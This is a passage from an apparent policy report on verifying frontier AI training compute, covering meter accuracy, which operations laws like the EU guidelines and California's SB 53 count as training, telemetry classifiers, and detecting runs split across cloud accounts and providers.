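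A simple formula using power, memory activity and traffic between the chips had a median error of 15.1%. The error fell to 12.9% using power alone, and to 10.4% with a small neural network using all three readings. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, an earlier test by the same experimenter, had a mean error of 4.5% on a single small computer.

The experimenter then designed workloads to deceive the V100 estimator. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate understated the operation count by 41%. If no workload could do worse, a verifier could multiply every estimate by 1.7 to get a safe upper bound, tighter than the factor of 2.5 from chip-hours. But a test on two chips can't establish the worst case for a cluster of thousands. And all the V100 workloads used 16-bit arithmetic, so the calibration might not hold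 for 8-bit training.

### How often to read the meter

A counter that keeps a running total gives the same total whether it is read once a month or once a second. More frequent readings make the total more accurate only if the hardware reports averages or brief samples, as current Nvidia monitoring tools do.

Hourly readings show when a lease began, when a chip failed and whether the count is consistent with the building's power use. Readings every second can help distinguish training from other work. Over 90 days, the 35,000 chips in the example would produce about 272 billion values if read every second, 76 million if read hourly and 105,000 if read monthly.

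A verifier also has to choose between readings per chip, per server or per job. Per-chip readings let the verifier identify a faulty or altered meter. Per-server totals reduce the number of records, usually by a factor of eight. Per-job totals are closest to what the law requires, but the verifier then depends on the scheduling software to show which chips took part.

Power readings also cost more at finer levels. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, but precise readings for each chip may require changes to the servers and thousands of additional components.

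With 100,000 chips, a failure occurs about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues consider individual chip logs unwieldy. They suggest that regulators instead accept the average number of chips in use, their average utilization and the total running time. An auditor could recalculate the total from these summaries, but would still need some of the underlying records to check the summaries themselves.

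### What finer readings reveal

Detailed readings can expose a developer's methods. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software used readings from individual servers to distinguish ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. The researchers ran most of the workloads themselves under fairly uniform conditions, so the software might do worse in a commercial data center. Even so, a regulator that collected such readings would hold information that the developer's competitors would want.

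Large-scale training usually proceeds in steps, and the chips exchange results at the end of each. Readings taken every second could therefore show how long a step takes and when the developer changes the procedure. Hourly averages would hide the steps but could still show restarts and major changes. The Jetson report also cites research on extracting information about a model's parameters from power and temperature readings, though its author expects this to be much harder than estimating operations.

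The FlexHEG logs proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* could also include hashes of the training data, so that an auditor could check which data the developer used. Such records would have to be very well protected.

If a developer publishes its model's parameter count, anyone who knows the total number of training operations can estimate the number of training tokens by dividing that total by six times the parameter count. A regulator should therefore treat even a single precise total as confidential.

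One compromise is for the chip to store hourly readings and send only a monthly total, with a signed hash of the stored readings. If something looked wrong, the regulator could ask for particular hours and use the hash to check whether the operator had changed them. This would limit routine disclosure, but the operator would have to keep the hourly readings safe for as long as the regulator might need them.

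### The least detail that settles the question

For a small company, allocated chip-hours by chip type can be enough to show that its training compute stayed below a legal threshold. Even at the dense 8-bit peak rate, fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours can't reach the EU threshold, and fewer than 14 million can't reach California's. A company with 150 H100s and no other AI chips therefore can't train a model from scratch past the EU threshold within a year, and a company with 1,500 can't pass California's. The verifier doesn't need utilization figures or information about the model, but it must know that the list of chips is complete.

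A verifier can't use chip-hours to show that a developer exceeded a threshold, because the chips may have been idle. Showing that requires an operation count for one model's training. If the count is well above 1.5 × 10^26, the model is over California's threshold even after the verifier subtracts as much repeated work as in the MIRI example.

Between these cases, monthly totals of operations are usually enough. Suppose a developer used 40 million H100-hours, enough for up to 2.8 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. If secure meters record only 6 × 10^25, the model is below California's threshold, and the regulator does not need hourly readings or details of the training method.

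Near the threshold, the verifier needs more information about the model. In the example at the start of this section, the meter shows 1.0 × 10^26 operations and the six-times formula gives 7.5 × 10^25. One full repetition of the forward pass would explain the difference. If the developer said it had used only selective recomputation on short texts, which should add about 3%, roughly 2.3 × 10^25 operations would be unexplained.

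The verifier needs the number of active parameters and tokens, the lengths of the texts and the recomputation method to make this comparison. Developers may guard some of these details more closely than data on their chips' activity. An independent auditor could examine them and give the regulator only the corrected total and its likely error.

The operation count may depend on small choices in the calculation. The Frontier Model Forum would allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Two honest calculations of the same training run could therefore give 9.8 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^26 operations. More frequent or detailed readings would not resolve this difference, so the regulator would have to specify which calculation to use.

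## Which metered operations count as training

A secure meter counts all the operations a chip performs, whereas a compute threshold applies to the training of a single model. A developer also uses its chips to answer customers' questions, run experiments and train other models. To calculate from meter readings how much compute counts toward the threshold, a verifier needs a legal rule on which work to include and evidence of which work the chips were doing.

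### What the current rules include

The European Commission guidelines that allow the 30% margin also contain the most detailed published rule. A developer should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. That includes pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected dataset. It also includes generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model), unless the data is public. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the operations used to generate all 100.

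Developers also don't have to count evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, because these only diagnose the model. They can omit research that helped the model only through what the staff learned from it, including failed experiments in generating synthetic data. They can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score the main model's answers, and the training of a teacher model in distillation. But if the teacher then generates private training data for the new model, the developer has to count the operations used to generate it.

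Some of these distinctions are hard to apply. A developer that keeps 10 of 100 generated samples must count the compute used for all 100, but one that rejects the whole batch as a failed experiment counts none. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it from other public data. As written, the exemption also seems to cover data that a developer generated for its own model and then published.

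Erben and colleagues, who advised on the guidelines, proposed instead to count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This would exclude most synthetic data, because a developer could reuse it for another model, although they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one larger model, the Commission's rule on combined models would give a total of 10^26, while Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, giving 10^25.

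California's much shorter rule, in SB 53, counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification of the model, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The statute does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned experiments, so a developer could argue for leaving all three out of the count. New York's original RAISE Act also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the legislature removed that provision when it adopted California's definition, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

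Reinforcement learning is harder to classify than pre-training. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers call the attempts rollouts, and producing them is inference, the same kind of computation as answering a customer. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning. The natural reading includes rollouts, since the model could not learn without them, but the statute doesn't mention them explicitly.

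The Commission does not mention rollouts, but its rule on synthetic data almost certainly covers them, including the ones a developer discards, because they are private, model-generated data used for training. Erben and colleagues would explicitly count rollouts because rollouts depend on the model's current state.

Researchers and developers count training operations differently. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares training methods by the operations spent updating the models, excluding generation. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, follows the Commission's hardware formula and counts far more operations. During each stage of reinforcement learning, 32 extra chips ran judge models to score the answers, and the report counts those chips for the whole stage. The Commission exempts the training of auxiliary models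 but does not say whether running them counts, so including the judge models' chips was the cautious choice.

### Counting the whole project

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, is mainly concerned with loopholes. If some kinds of work are exempt, developers will have a reason to move work into them. The paper proposes seven principles:

1. Count all the cost and compute that went into a project.
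2. Leave out open resources that the developer obtained free from others.
3. Let developers exempt work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where precise figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which triggers the duties.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

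Under the first principle, teacher models, abandoned versions and evaluations count toward training compute. Casper and his co-authors illustrate this with DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. V3 had learned partly from R1, another DeepSeek model, but the figure did not include the cost of training R1.

The second principle has an exception to stop developers from publishing a half-finished model and then building on it without counting the compute used to make it. Regulators could still count the compute used for anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. A similar exception would close the gap in the Commission's exemption for public synthetic data.

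The third principle is the most disputed. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety work, because it is often hard to separate from work that makes a model more capable. Casper and his co-authors recognize this difficulty and would exempt safety work only with a rigorous justification that an auditor could check. The exemption would avoid penalizing developers for safety training, but a meter could not help verify it, because chips do the same arithmetic whatever the developer's purpose. Where safety training uses little compute, as in the example below, it may be simpler to count it.

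### One log, two totals

The invented log below covers the period in which one company developed a new model. The company also trained a larger teacher model, which generated the synthetic data. For simplicity, the example assumes that no chip repeated calculations to save memory. The last two columns apply the Commission's guidelines and the seven principles.

| Work | Operations (× 10^25) | Commission | Seven principles |
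|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.0 | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | 0.8 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning for new skills | 0.1 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning only to refuse dangerous requests | 0.1 | Counts | Exempt, if justified |
| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | 1.6 | Almost certainly counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: parameter updates | 0.4 | Counts | Counts |
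| Training the reward model | 0.3 | Exempt | Counts |
| Training the teacher model | 2.0 | Exempt | Counts |
| Abandoned versions of the model | 1.2 | Exempt | Counts |
| Capability evaluations | 0.2 | Exempt | Counts |
| Answering customers | 30.0 | Exempt | Exempt |
| **Total for the model** | **41.7 on the meters** | **8.0** | **11.6** |

The model used 8.0 × 10^25 operations by the Commission's method of counting and 1.16 × 10^26 by the seven principles. It would be below California's threshold if the state adopted the Commission's method and above it if the state adopted the principles, even though the meters would be equally accurate in both cases.

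The activities that SB 53 currently names total 7.2 × 10^25 operations with the rollouts and 5.6 × 10^25 without them. The developer could also choose whether to count the synthetic data. None of these choices would put the model over California's threshold, but they could determine whether a model about a third larger crosses it. A regulator therefore has to settle the counting rule before using metering.

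### Gaps that a better count would not close

Some techniques make a model more capable without using much of the compute that counts under the laws. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four of them: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, expanding a model and spending more compute on inference. They wrote when the federal order was the main US rule, and legislators have since partly closed the fine-tuning loophole.

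The federal order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it once it used more than 15% of the original training compute, because at about that point it produced a statistically significant improvement in performance. California and New York now count all fine-tuning, which is stricter and simpler, because the verifier doesn't have to check whether it passed 15%.

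The count still largely leaves out distillation. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and then a student with 5 × 10^24, plus a small amount to generate the teacher's outputs. The teacher is over every threshold, but the student is below even the European one. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about ten times when a developer reuses a model. With the full tenfold allowance, the student would count as having used 5 × 10^25 operations.

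In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a trained model and then continues training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute. With the largest saving, a developer would need 2.4 × 10^25 operations for training that normally takes 10^26. The Commission's rule requires developers to count the compute behind any existing parameters they build on, but not the compute that expansion saves.

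A meter can verify how many operations the chips performed, but not how many they would have needed without a compute-saving technique. To adjust for the savings, regulators would have to set a multiplier based on research and apply it to the metered figure.

The fourth gap concerns inference after release. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or tries many answers. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 training operations, around a third of the EU threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found none that imposes duties based on inference compute.

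### Telling training from other work

Once the law has defined training, the verifier still has to find training in the records. The early experiment that Heim and colleagues cited in 2024 was 95% accurate at telling one kind of AI model from another, using data from MIT's Supercloud, a research cluster. That result does not measure how well a verifier could separate training from inference.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested that separation using only nine metrics from NVML, Nvidia's basic monitoring interface, sampled once a second. Collecting them did not measurably slow the chips, and none gave access to a customer's data or model.

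Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. The runs totaled about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. The training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters.

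The researchers divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated features such as average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the results of 400 decision trees, then classified each window as training or not. To avoid testing the classifier on runs it was trained on, they put all the windows from each run in either the classifier's training data or its test data.

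The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged about 3.1% of the others. The 98.2% figure covers nearly all the runs, including 421 in which the researchers disguised the training. When its training data included all nine GPU models, the classifier made no errors on new, undisguised runs. When the researchers withheld one kind of undisguised workload at a time from the training data, the classifier's accuracy on the withheld kind averaged 97.6%.

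The classifier was also more than 99% accurate on each GPU model when trained only on data from the other eight. A regulator therefore might not need a new classifier for every new chip, at least for Nvidia's chips.

Deliberate disguise, particularly of a kind new to the classifier, could greatly reduce accuracy. All these results also depend on genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari say a deployed system would need a protected path for the readings, signatures on the data sent to the verifier, and a check that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Today's chips don't protect the NVML readings in this way, so the experiment shows what a verifier could learn from a secure chip.

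The test was also small. The average run used about five minutes of GPU time, and the largest used eight GPUs, whereas a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of GPUs for months. Larger jobs may be easier to recognize, because the chips have to exchange results in regular patterns, and the classifier did very well on the multi-GPU runs. But nobody can infer from this experiment what its error rate would be in a commercial data center, especially one where the operator moves chips between many different jobs.

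Even a small error rate matters when most of the work is inference. In the example log, the company used 3 × 10^26 operations to answer customers. If the classifier wrongly labeled 3.1% of that work as training, it would add 9.3 × 10^24 operations, almost the whole EU threshold. The errors would probably be concentrated in a few unusual jobs, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger. A classifier would be safer for choosing which jobs to inspect than for calculating a model's training compute.

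Rahman and Tajdari also offer a physical argument that training is hard to hide. For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as many operations as inference, so it should use about three times as much energy. This helps if the verifier knows how many tokens a job processed. But power readings alone might not distinguish training on a million tokens from inference on three million, because the two could use similar amounts of energy. The classifier also relies on patterns over time and in memory use, which are probably needed to tell such cases apart.

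Erben and colleagues suggest the simpler indicator of whether a customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough to train a large model. A cloud provider can check this from its billing records. Meeting it shows that the customer could have trained a large model, but not whether they did.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Rahman and Tajdari do not list reinforcement learning among their training runs. This omission matters because a classifier could correctly identify everything a chip does and still give the wrong legal total.

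A dense model uses about two operations per parameter to generate a token and about six to train on it. If the developer trains once on every generated token, generation takes a quarter of the operations. If the developer generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every six in training, or 77% of the total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a similar 4:1 ratio of inference to training for a case of decentralized reinforcement learning.

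The ratio can be far higher when the model searches through many possibilities. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on the result took about 10^11. A count that included only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the operations.

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) breaks down the training time for an experiment in which a small model learned to suggest approaches to a problem, and a second model, whose parameters did not change, tried to solve the problem using the suggestions. A typical training step took about 413 seconds. Producing the suggestions took 18 seconds, the second model spent around 300 seconds writing answers, and a judge spent 85 seconds scoring them. Updating the small model took only about 10 seconds.

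A classifier that examined such a step in 30-second windows would find the update in one or two of about 14 windows. If the developer generated the answers and ran the updates on separate chips, the chips generating answers would never perform an update. Their telemetry would correctly show inference, and whether that inference served training would depend on what the developer did with the answers.

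An experiment's definition of training can hide this problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which tests a method based on electrical measurements, defines a five-second window as training only if it contains at least one complete parameter update. That definition is sensible for testing a detector, but under it a detector would be correct to label every rollout as inference, even though the threshold laws probably count rollouts as training.

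On the example log, a perfect classifier of this kind would exclude the rollouts and the synthetic data generation because they are inference. It would include the teacher, the reward model and the abandoned versions because they all involve parameter updates. Its total would be 9.1 × 10^25 operations, compared with 8.0 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule and 1.16 × 10^26 under the seven principles.

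Some work also changes category after the chips have finished it. A developer may train several versions of a model in March and not know which ones it will abandon until it chooses between them in May. It may also save answers written for customers and train on them later. In both cases, the signed record could not have contained the right label when it was made. The developer would need to correct the labels once the model was finished and keep the original records so that an auditor could see what had changed.

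### Labeling jobs and auditing the labels

One remedy is to require the operator to label every job and let an auditor check a sample. The scheduling system already tracks which job each chip was running. It could also record each job's category, such as pre-training, rollouts or customer service, and the model the job was for. The meter would count the operations, and the itemized report proposed by Casper et al. would explain how the developer added them up.

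The meter makes false labels harder to use because the categories have to add up to the metered total. A developer could not omit the rollouts without leaving a gap, so it would have to report them as something else, and the auditor could ask for evidence. If the developer reported them as serving customers, the evidence could be requests from real accounts and the bills for them.

A fairly small sample could uncover large-scale mislabeling. Suppose the company in the example were subject to the seven principles and wanted to report less than 10^26 operations. It would have to relabel at least 1.6 × 10^25 operations as exempt, about 5% of all the work labeled exempt. An auditor who drew 60 short pieces of that work, each with a chance proportional to its operations, would have about a 95% chance of drawing at least one mislabeled piece. The sample would have to be larger if the company were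 closer to the threshold.

The auditor would also have to recognize false labels. Pre-training labeled as customer service would be fairly easy to identify from the program and probably from telemetry. Rollouts would be harder to identify, because the chips might run the same software to generate them as to serve customers. The auditor would have to find out where the outputs went, so the developer would need to record which stored outputs each training job had read. The FlexHEG logs described earlier could record this automatically, because they list the work that may have contributed to a model's final parameters.

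Regulators could reduce paperwork by ignoring small items. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of work that together makes up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. This seems too generous near a threshold. A developer with a full count of 1.2 × 10^25 operations could leave out 2.3 × 10^24 and report 9.7 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. A 1% or 2% cutoff would still exempt most minor jobs.

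### Setting the threshold on all compute

Another remedy is to count all the operations a company's chips perform and base the legal duties on that total. The verifier would not have to distinguish training from inference, and the developer would gain nothing by relabeling its work. Inference arguably also belongs in the count because it affects what a model can do. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests approximating capability with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute.

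But a company's total inference mostly reflects how many customers it has. Answering a million easy questions may take as much compute as working on one very hard problem, and a regulator can learn much about the model's abilities only from the second. In the example, 72% of the company's operations went to answering customers. A company that trained nothing and only ran other developers' models could also pass 10^26 operations with enough customers. A limit or declaration for each request, such as the inference budgets Caparelli Piochi proposes, would be more useful for judging a model's abilities than a company-wide total.

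A related approach is to regulate clusters by their speed, which a verifier can calculate from the list of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. Two of those four would regulate clusters above 10^17 or 10^18 operations per second and prohibit those above 10^19 or 10^20. A third would start regulating at the equivalent of 16 H100s. These limits apply whether the chips are training or answering questions. But all three proposals also set thresholds for training, so their drafters evidently did not think speed limits could fully replace them.

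For current laws, total compute would work better as a trigger for an audit than as the threshold itself. A developer above a set total would have to label its jobs, and any job it could not show to be exempt would count as training. A developer with poor records would therefore risk having exempt jobs counted as training.

The company could make the task easier by serving customers on separate chips. In the example, the meters on its other chips would read 1.17 × 10^26 operations. To bring its count down to 8.0 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule, it would have to document 3.7 × 10^25 operations of exempt work, mainly on the teacher and the abandoned versions. The auditor would still check a sample of the customer chips for rollouts, but would not have to classify every job run on them.

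## Adding up records across accounts, providers and split runs

Even when every job is labeled correctly, a verifier that looks at one account at a time can miss a large training run. Suppose one cloud provider, North, has two large customer accounts and another, South, has one. The signed records for each account show 4 × 10^25 training operations, well below California's threshold of 10^26, but the total across all three is 1.2 × 10^26. If one developer used all three accounts to train a single model, that model is over the threshold, whereas the total has no legal meaning if the accounts belong to unrelated companies.

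### Four totals

Suppose one developer does control all three accounts and holds the one at South through a subsidiary. It used 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning on the same model months later, and 10^25 for an unrelated model. A verifier could calculate four totals from these records.

| Total | What it adds up | Operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
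| Per account | All the work under one account | 4 × 10^25 for each of the three |
| Per legal owner | All the accounts of a company and of the companies it controls | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Per training run | One training effort, wherever it ran | 9 × 10^25 for pre-training |
| Per model | Every run that the law counts toward the finished model | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The threshold laws apply to each model's total training compute, including later stages such as reinforcement learning. In the example, a verifier that counted only the pre-training run would wrongly conclude that the model was below California's threshold.

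The total per legal owner is easier to calculate, because the verifier has to know who controls each account but not what the work was for. It can serve as an upper limit on the compute used for any model the owner trained from scratch, but the limit fails when two companies train a model together. If each contributed 6 × 10^25 operations, their model would exceed the threshold even though neither company's total did. The verifier also has to decide how far ownership extends. If it treated the subsidiary as a separate company, the developer's total would fall to 8 × 10^25.

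### One split run or three customers

Common ownership is the obvious evidence for linking accounts, but companies can hide it behind subsidiaries and shell companies. In August 2026, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, stopped requiring US companies to report their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control them), according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). US regulators thereby lost one way to uncover common ownership. Even known common ownership doesn't show that two accounts were used for the same training run, because a large company may train several models at once.

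Timing can narrow the search. If one account stops recording usage on the day another starts with a similar number of chips, the second may have taken over the first one's work. But leases often start and end on round dates, so some unrelated accounts will match by chance.

The data that accounts exchange is better evidence, though its strength depends on how the developer splits the run. If the accounts work in sequence, each has to pass the partly trained model to the next. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes when stored in 16-bit numbers, and a single transfer of that size doesn't stand out in a data center. If the accounts work at the same time, they have to keep exchanging updates for as long as the run lasts, and a provider can measure this traffic without reading it.

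A shared checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) comes closest to proving that two accounts' records belong to the same training run. If the last checkpoint saved under one account has the same hash as the first one loaded under another, the second job continued from the first. The verifier can compare the hashes without seeing the model. However, unrelated customers who download the same public model will also have matching hashes, so a match is a reason to ask for an explanation. The absence of a match shows very little, because changing a single parameter produces a different hash.

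A regulator could avoid some of this work by requiring the developer to list every lease that contributed to a model. The regulator would then look for accounts with the same owner that were not on the list. The developer could still lie, but only by making a specific false statement that the regulator could check against the providers' records.

### Running totals at each provider

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud providers to identify their customers, much as banks do. The government would set a compute threshold with industry's help and adjust it over time so that it covered only frontier development. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would also build enough expertise to run the scheme and would seek similar rules abroad.

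Egan and Heim's running chip-hour totals would show only part of the split run in the example. Suppose the regulator sets the limit at 70 million H100-hours, which is about 10^26 operations at 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak rate, and asks for warnings at 25%, 50% and 75%. Each account has used about 28 million hours, or 40% of the limit. If North adds up its two accounts, it sees the customer at 80%, past all three warning levels, while South sees only 40%. Someone would have to combine the two providers' figures to find the full total of 120%.

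The lowest warning is therefore the most useful one for detecting split runs. All three accounts passed 25%, so the regulator would have three names to compare long before any of them approached the limit. If the developer had used five unconnected accounts with 2.4 × 10^25 operations each, none would have reached the lowest warning. A regulator can lower the threshold for that warning to catch smaller pieces, but it would then receive reports on more customers who are not training large models.

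The rate used to convert chip-hours into operations also affects who gets a warning. At the H100's peak 8-bit rate, 14 million chip-hours could reach 10^26 operations. If the regulator set the limit at 14 million chip-hours, each account in the example would be at twice the limit on its own, so nobody would have to combine the accounts' records. But many honest customers would also exceed the limit.

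### What a registry across providers would need

To combine the providers' figures, Seferis and Fist (2026) suggest in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers share information about large jobs with each other or report it to a central body. They call splitting up runs to avoid reporting "compute structuring", after the way money launderers break up bank transactions to stay below reporting limits. The reports could use customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy.

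Every provider has to use the same identifier for a given customer. If North calls a customer 1047 and South calls it K-22, the registry can't add up that customer's records. Providers could use a company registration number and replace it with a code before reporting. An ordinary hash would offer little protection, because anyone could hash every registration number in the country and look for a match. The registry could instead issue the codes and keep the list that links them to companies. It would also need to know which codes belong to the same corporate group, which has to come from outside the technical system.

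Resold capacity can make a total too high. Suppose South owns no chips and rents them from North. North reports 4 × 10^25 operations for South, and South reports the same operations for its customer. If South belongs to the developer's group, a registry that adds up all the group's records gets 1.6 × 10^26 instead of the correct 1.2 × 10^26. The registry can prevent this by counting each chip's work once, for the last customer in the chain. Signed records from the chips make that fairly simple because, unlike ordinary invoices, they include device identities and sequence numbers, and two reports that cite the same device and sequence numbers must describe the same work.

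Providers may not want a registry to know how much of their compute each customer uses. A standard cryptographic technique lets them contribute to a sum without disclosing their own figures. North and South agree on a secret random number for each customer. North adds the number to its figure, South subtracts it, and both send the result to the registry. If the random number is 37 and usage is measured in units of 10^25 operations, North's 8 becomes 45 and South's 4 becomes −33. The registry adds these and gets 12, the correct total. Real systems use very large random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so the registry can't learn anything about a provider's figure from the disguised version alone.

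With only two providers, either could work out the other's figure from the sum, so the registry would have to keep the sum secret from them. The technique also doesn't check the inputs. If North submitted 1 where it should have submitted 8, the registry would accept the result, and an auditor would still have to compare North's submission with its signed records. The sum omits the timing and traffic data that might show whether the work belonged to one run. Confidential summation is probably best suited to deciding which customers to examine more closely.

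Seferis and Fist think sharing information would be technically easy but politically hard, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on an international body and a standard procedure. Providers might start sharing voluntarily before then. The paper also assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and says the exact number is unimportant. But the number matters for split runs, because a thousand H100s at 40% utilization perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days, and far more than ten companies can probably rent out that many.

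### The US rule on remote access

A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also concerns how much computing a data center provides to particular customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center if they know the center will provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is there.

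The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads as one system, so an operator can't avoid it just by spreading chips across several buildings.

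This limit is on capacity, so nobody has to add up a customer's operations to apply it. A customer using 800 H100s for a week would exceed it, but one using 700 H100s for three years at 40% utilization would not, even though it would perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations, well past the EU threshold. It is also not entirely clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately. Morrison Foerster refers to computing provided to "companies", whereas *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, refers to "an entity".

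The rule could still help a future registry. To comply, suppliers and data-center operators have to find out where a customer's ultimate parent is based, which is a step toward working out which accounts belong together.

### A method for detecting split runs

Seferis and Fist's detection method uses information that cloud providers mostly have already. It begins by sorting individual jobs:

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is for. If the customer says training, the provider labels it "training".
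2. Otherwise, the provider compares three figures with set limits. They are the total operations the job could perform, its operations per second, and the bandwidth between its servers.
3. A job at or above all three limits gets the label "training". One that reaches only one or two gets "potentially training". A job below all three is "non-training", and the provider ignores it from then on.

The method then examines all of a customer's remaining jobs together:

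4. The provider goes through every time interval between the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest.
5. It adds up jobs that ran one after another. If their total reaches the legal threshold, or their average rate reaches the limit for operations per second, it marks the customer for inspection.
6. It does the same for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
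7. It repeats the test for combinations of the two, such as a pair of simultaneous jobs followed by a third.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a screening limit of 10^24 in step 2, a hundred times lower, because several smaller jobs may be parts of one run. The bandwidth limit would correspond to the fast connections in modern GPU clusters.

The data limit in step 6 would be the size of a frontier model multiplied by the expected number of updates, then reduced by a few orders of magnitude. For an 810-gigabyte model and 100,000 updates, the product is 81 million gigabytes. Dividing by a thousand would give a limit of 81,000 gigabytes over the whole run.

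Seferis and Fist base their rate limit on the expectation that developers will want a new model within about 18 months, because a slower run would produce an outdated one. They set the limit low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. The same expectation suggests that Egan and Heim's running totals could cover the previous 18 months, which would include almost any complete run without counting a customer's usage forever.

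Seferis and Fist also argue that a developer can disguise a training job only by adding activity, such as fake internet traffic, because it can't remove the operations that training requires. This argument is convincing for total operations but less so for bandwidth, since the amount of data that servers have to exchange depends on the training method.

### Testing the method on the example

Suppose each of the three accounts was active for 60 days. North's two accounts ran one after the other, and South's ran at the same time as North's second. If the registry knows that all three belong to one customer, step 5 gives 8 × 10^25 operations for North's two accounts, which is below the threshold. Step 7 adds South's account, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26, provided that South's account exchanged enough data with North's second.

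With the rate limit, the provider would have caught the developer much sooner. Training with 10^26 operations over three years requires an average of about 10^18 operations per second. Each account averaged 7.7 × 10^18 operations per second, so the provider would have flagged each one for inspection without combining its records with any others.

A rate limit this sensitive would also catch many companies that are nowhere near frontier training. About 1,100 H100s at their peak reach 10^18 operations per second. A customer who rented 1,200 H100s for one day of weather simulation would reach the limit, although the chips could perform at most a thousandth of California's threshold in that time. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer runs. They expect the burden to be small because few companies can afford frontier training, but the limit would not apply only to those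 companies. A regulator could remove most of the unnecessary cases by applying the limit only to jobs, or groups of jobs, that had already performed 10^24 operations, which takes about 11 days at that rate.

Seferis and Fist argue for the method from cases and do not run it on data, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would produce. They note that the public records of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, described earlier, could replace the crude sorting in steps 2 and 3. They tested it on real GPUs, but not on split runs.

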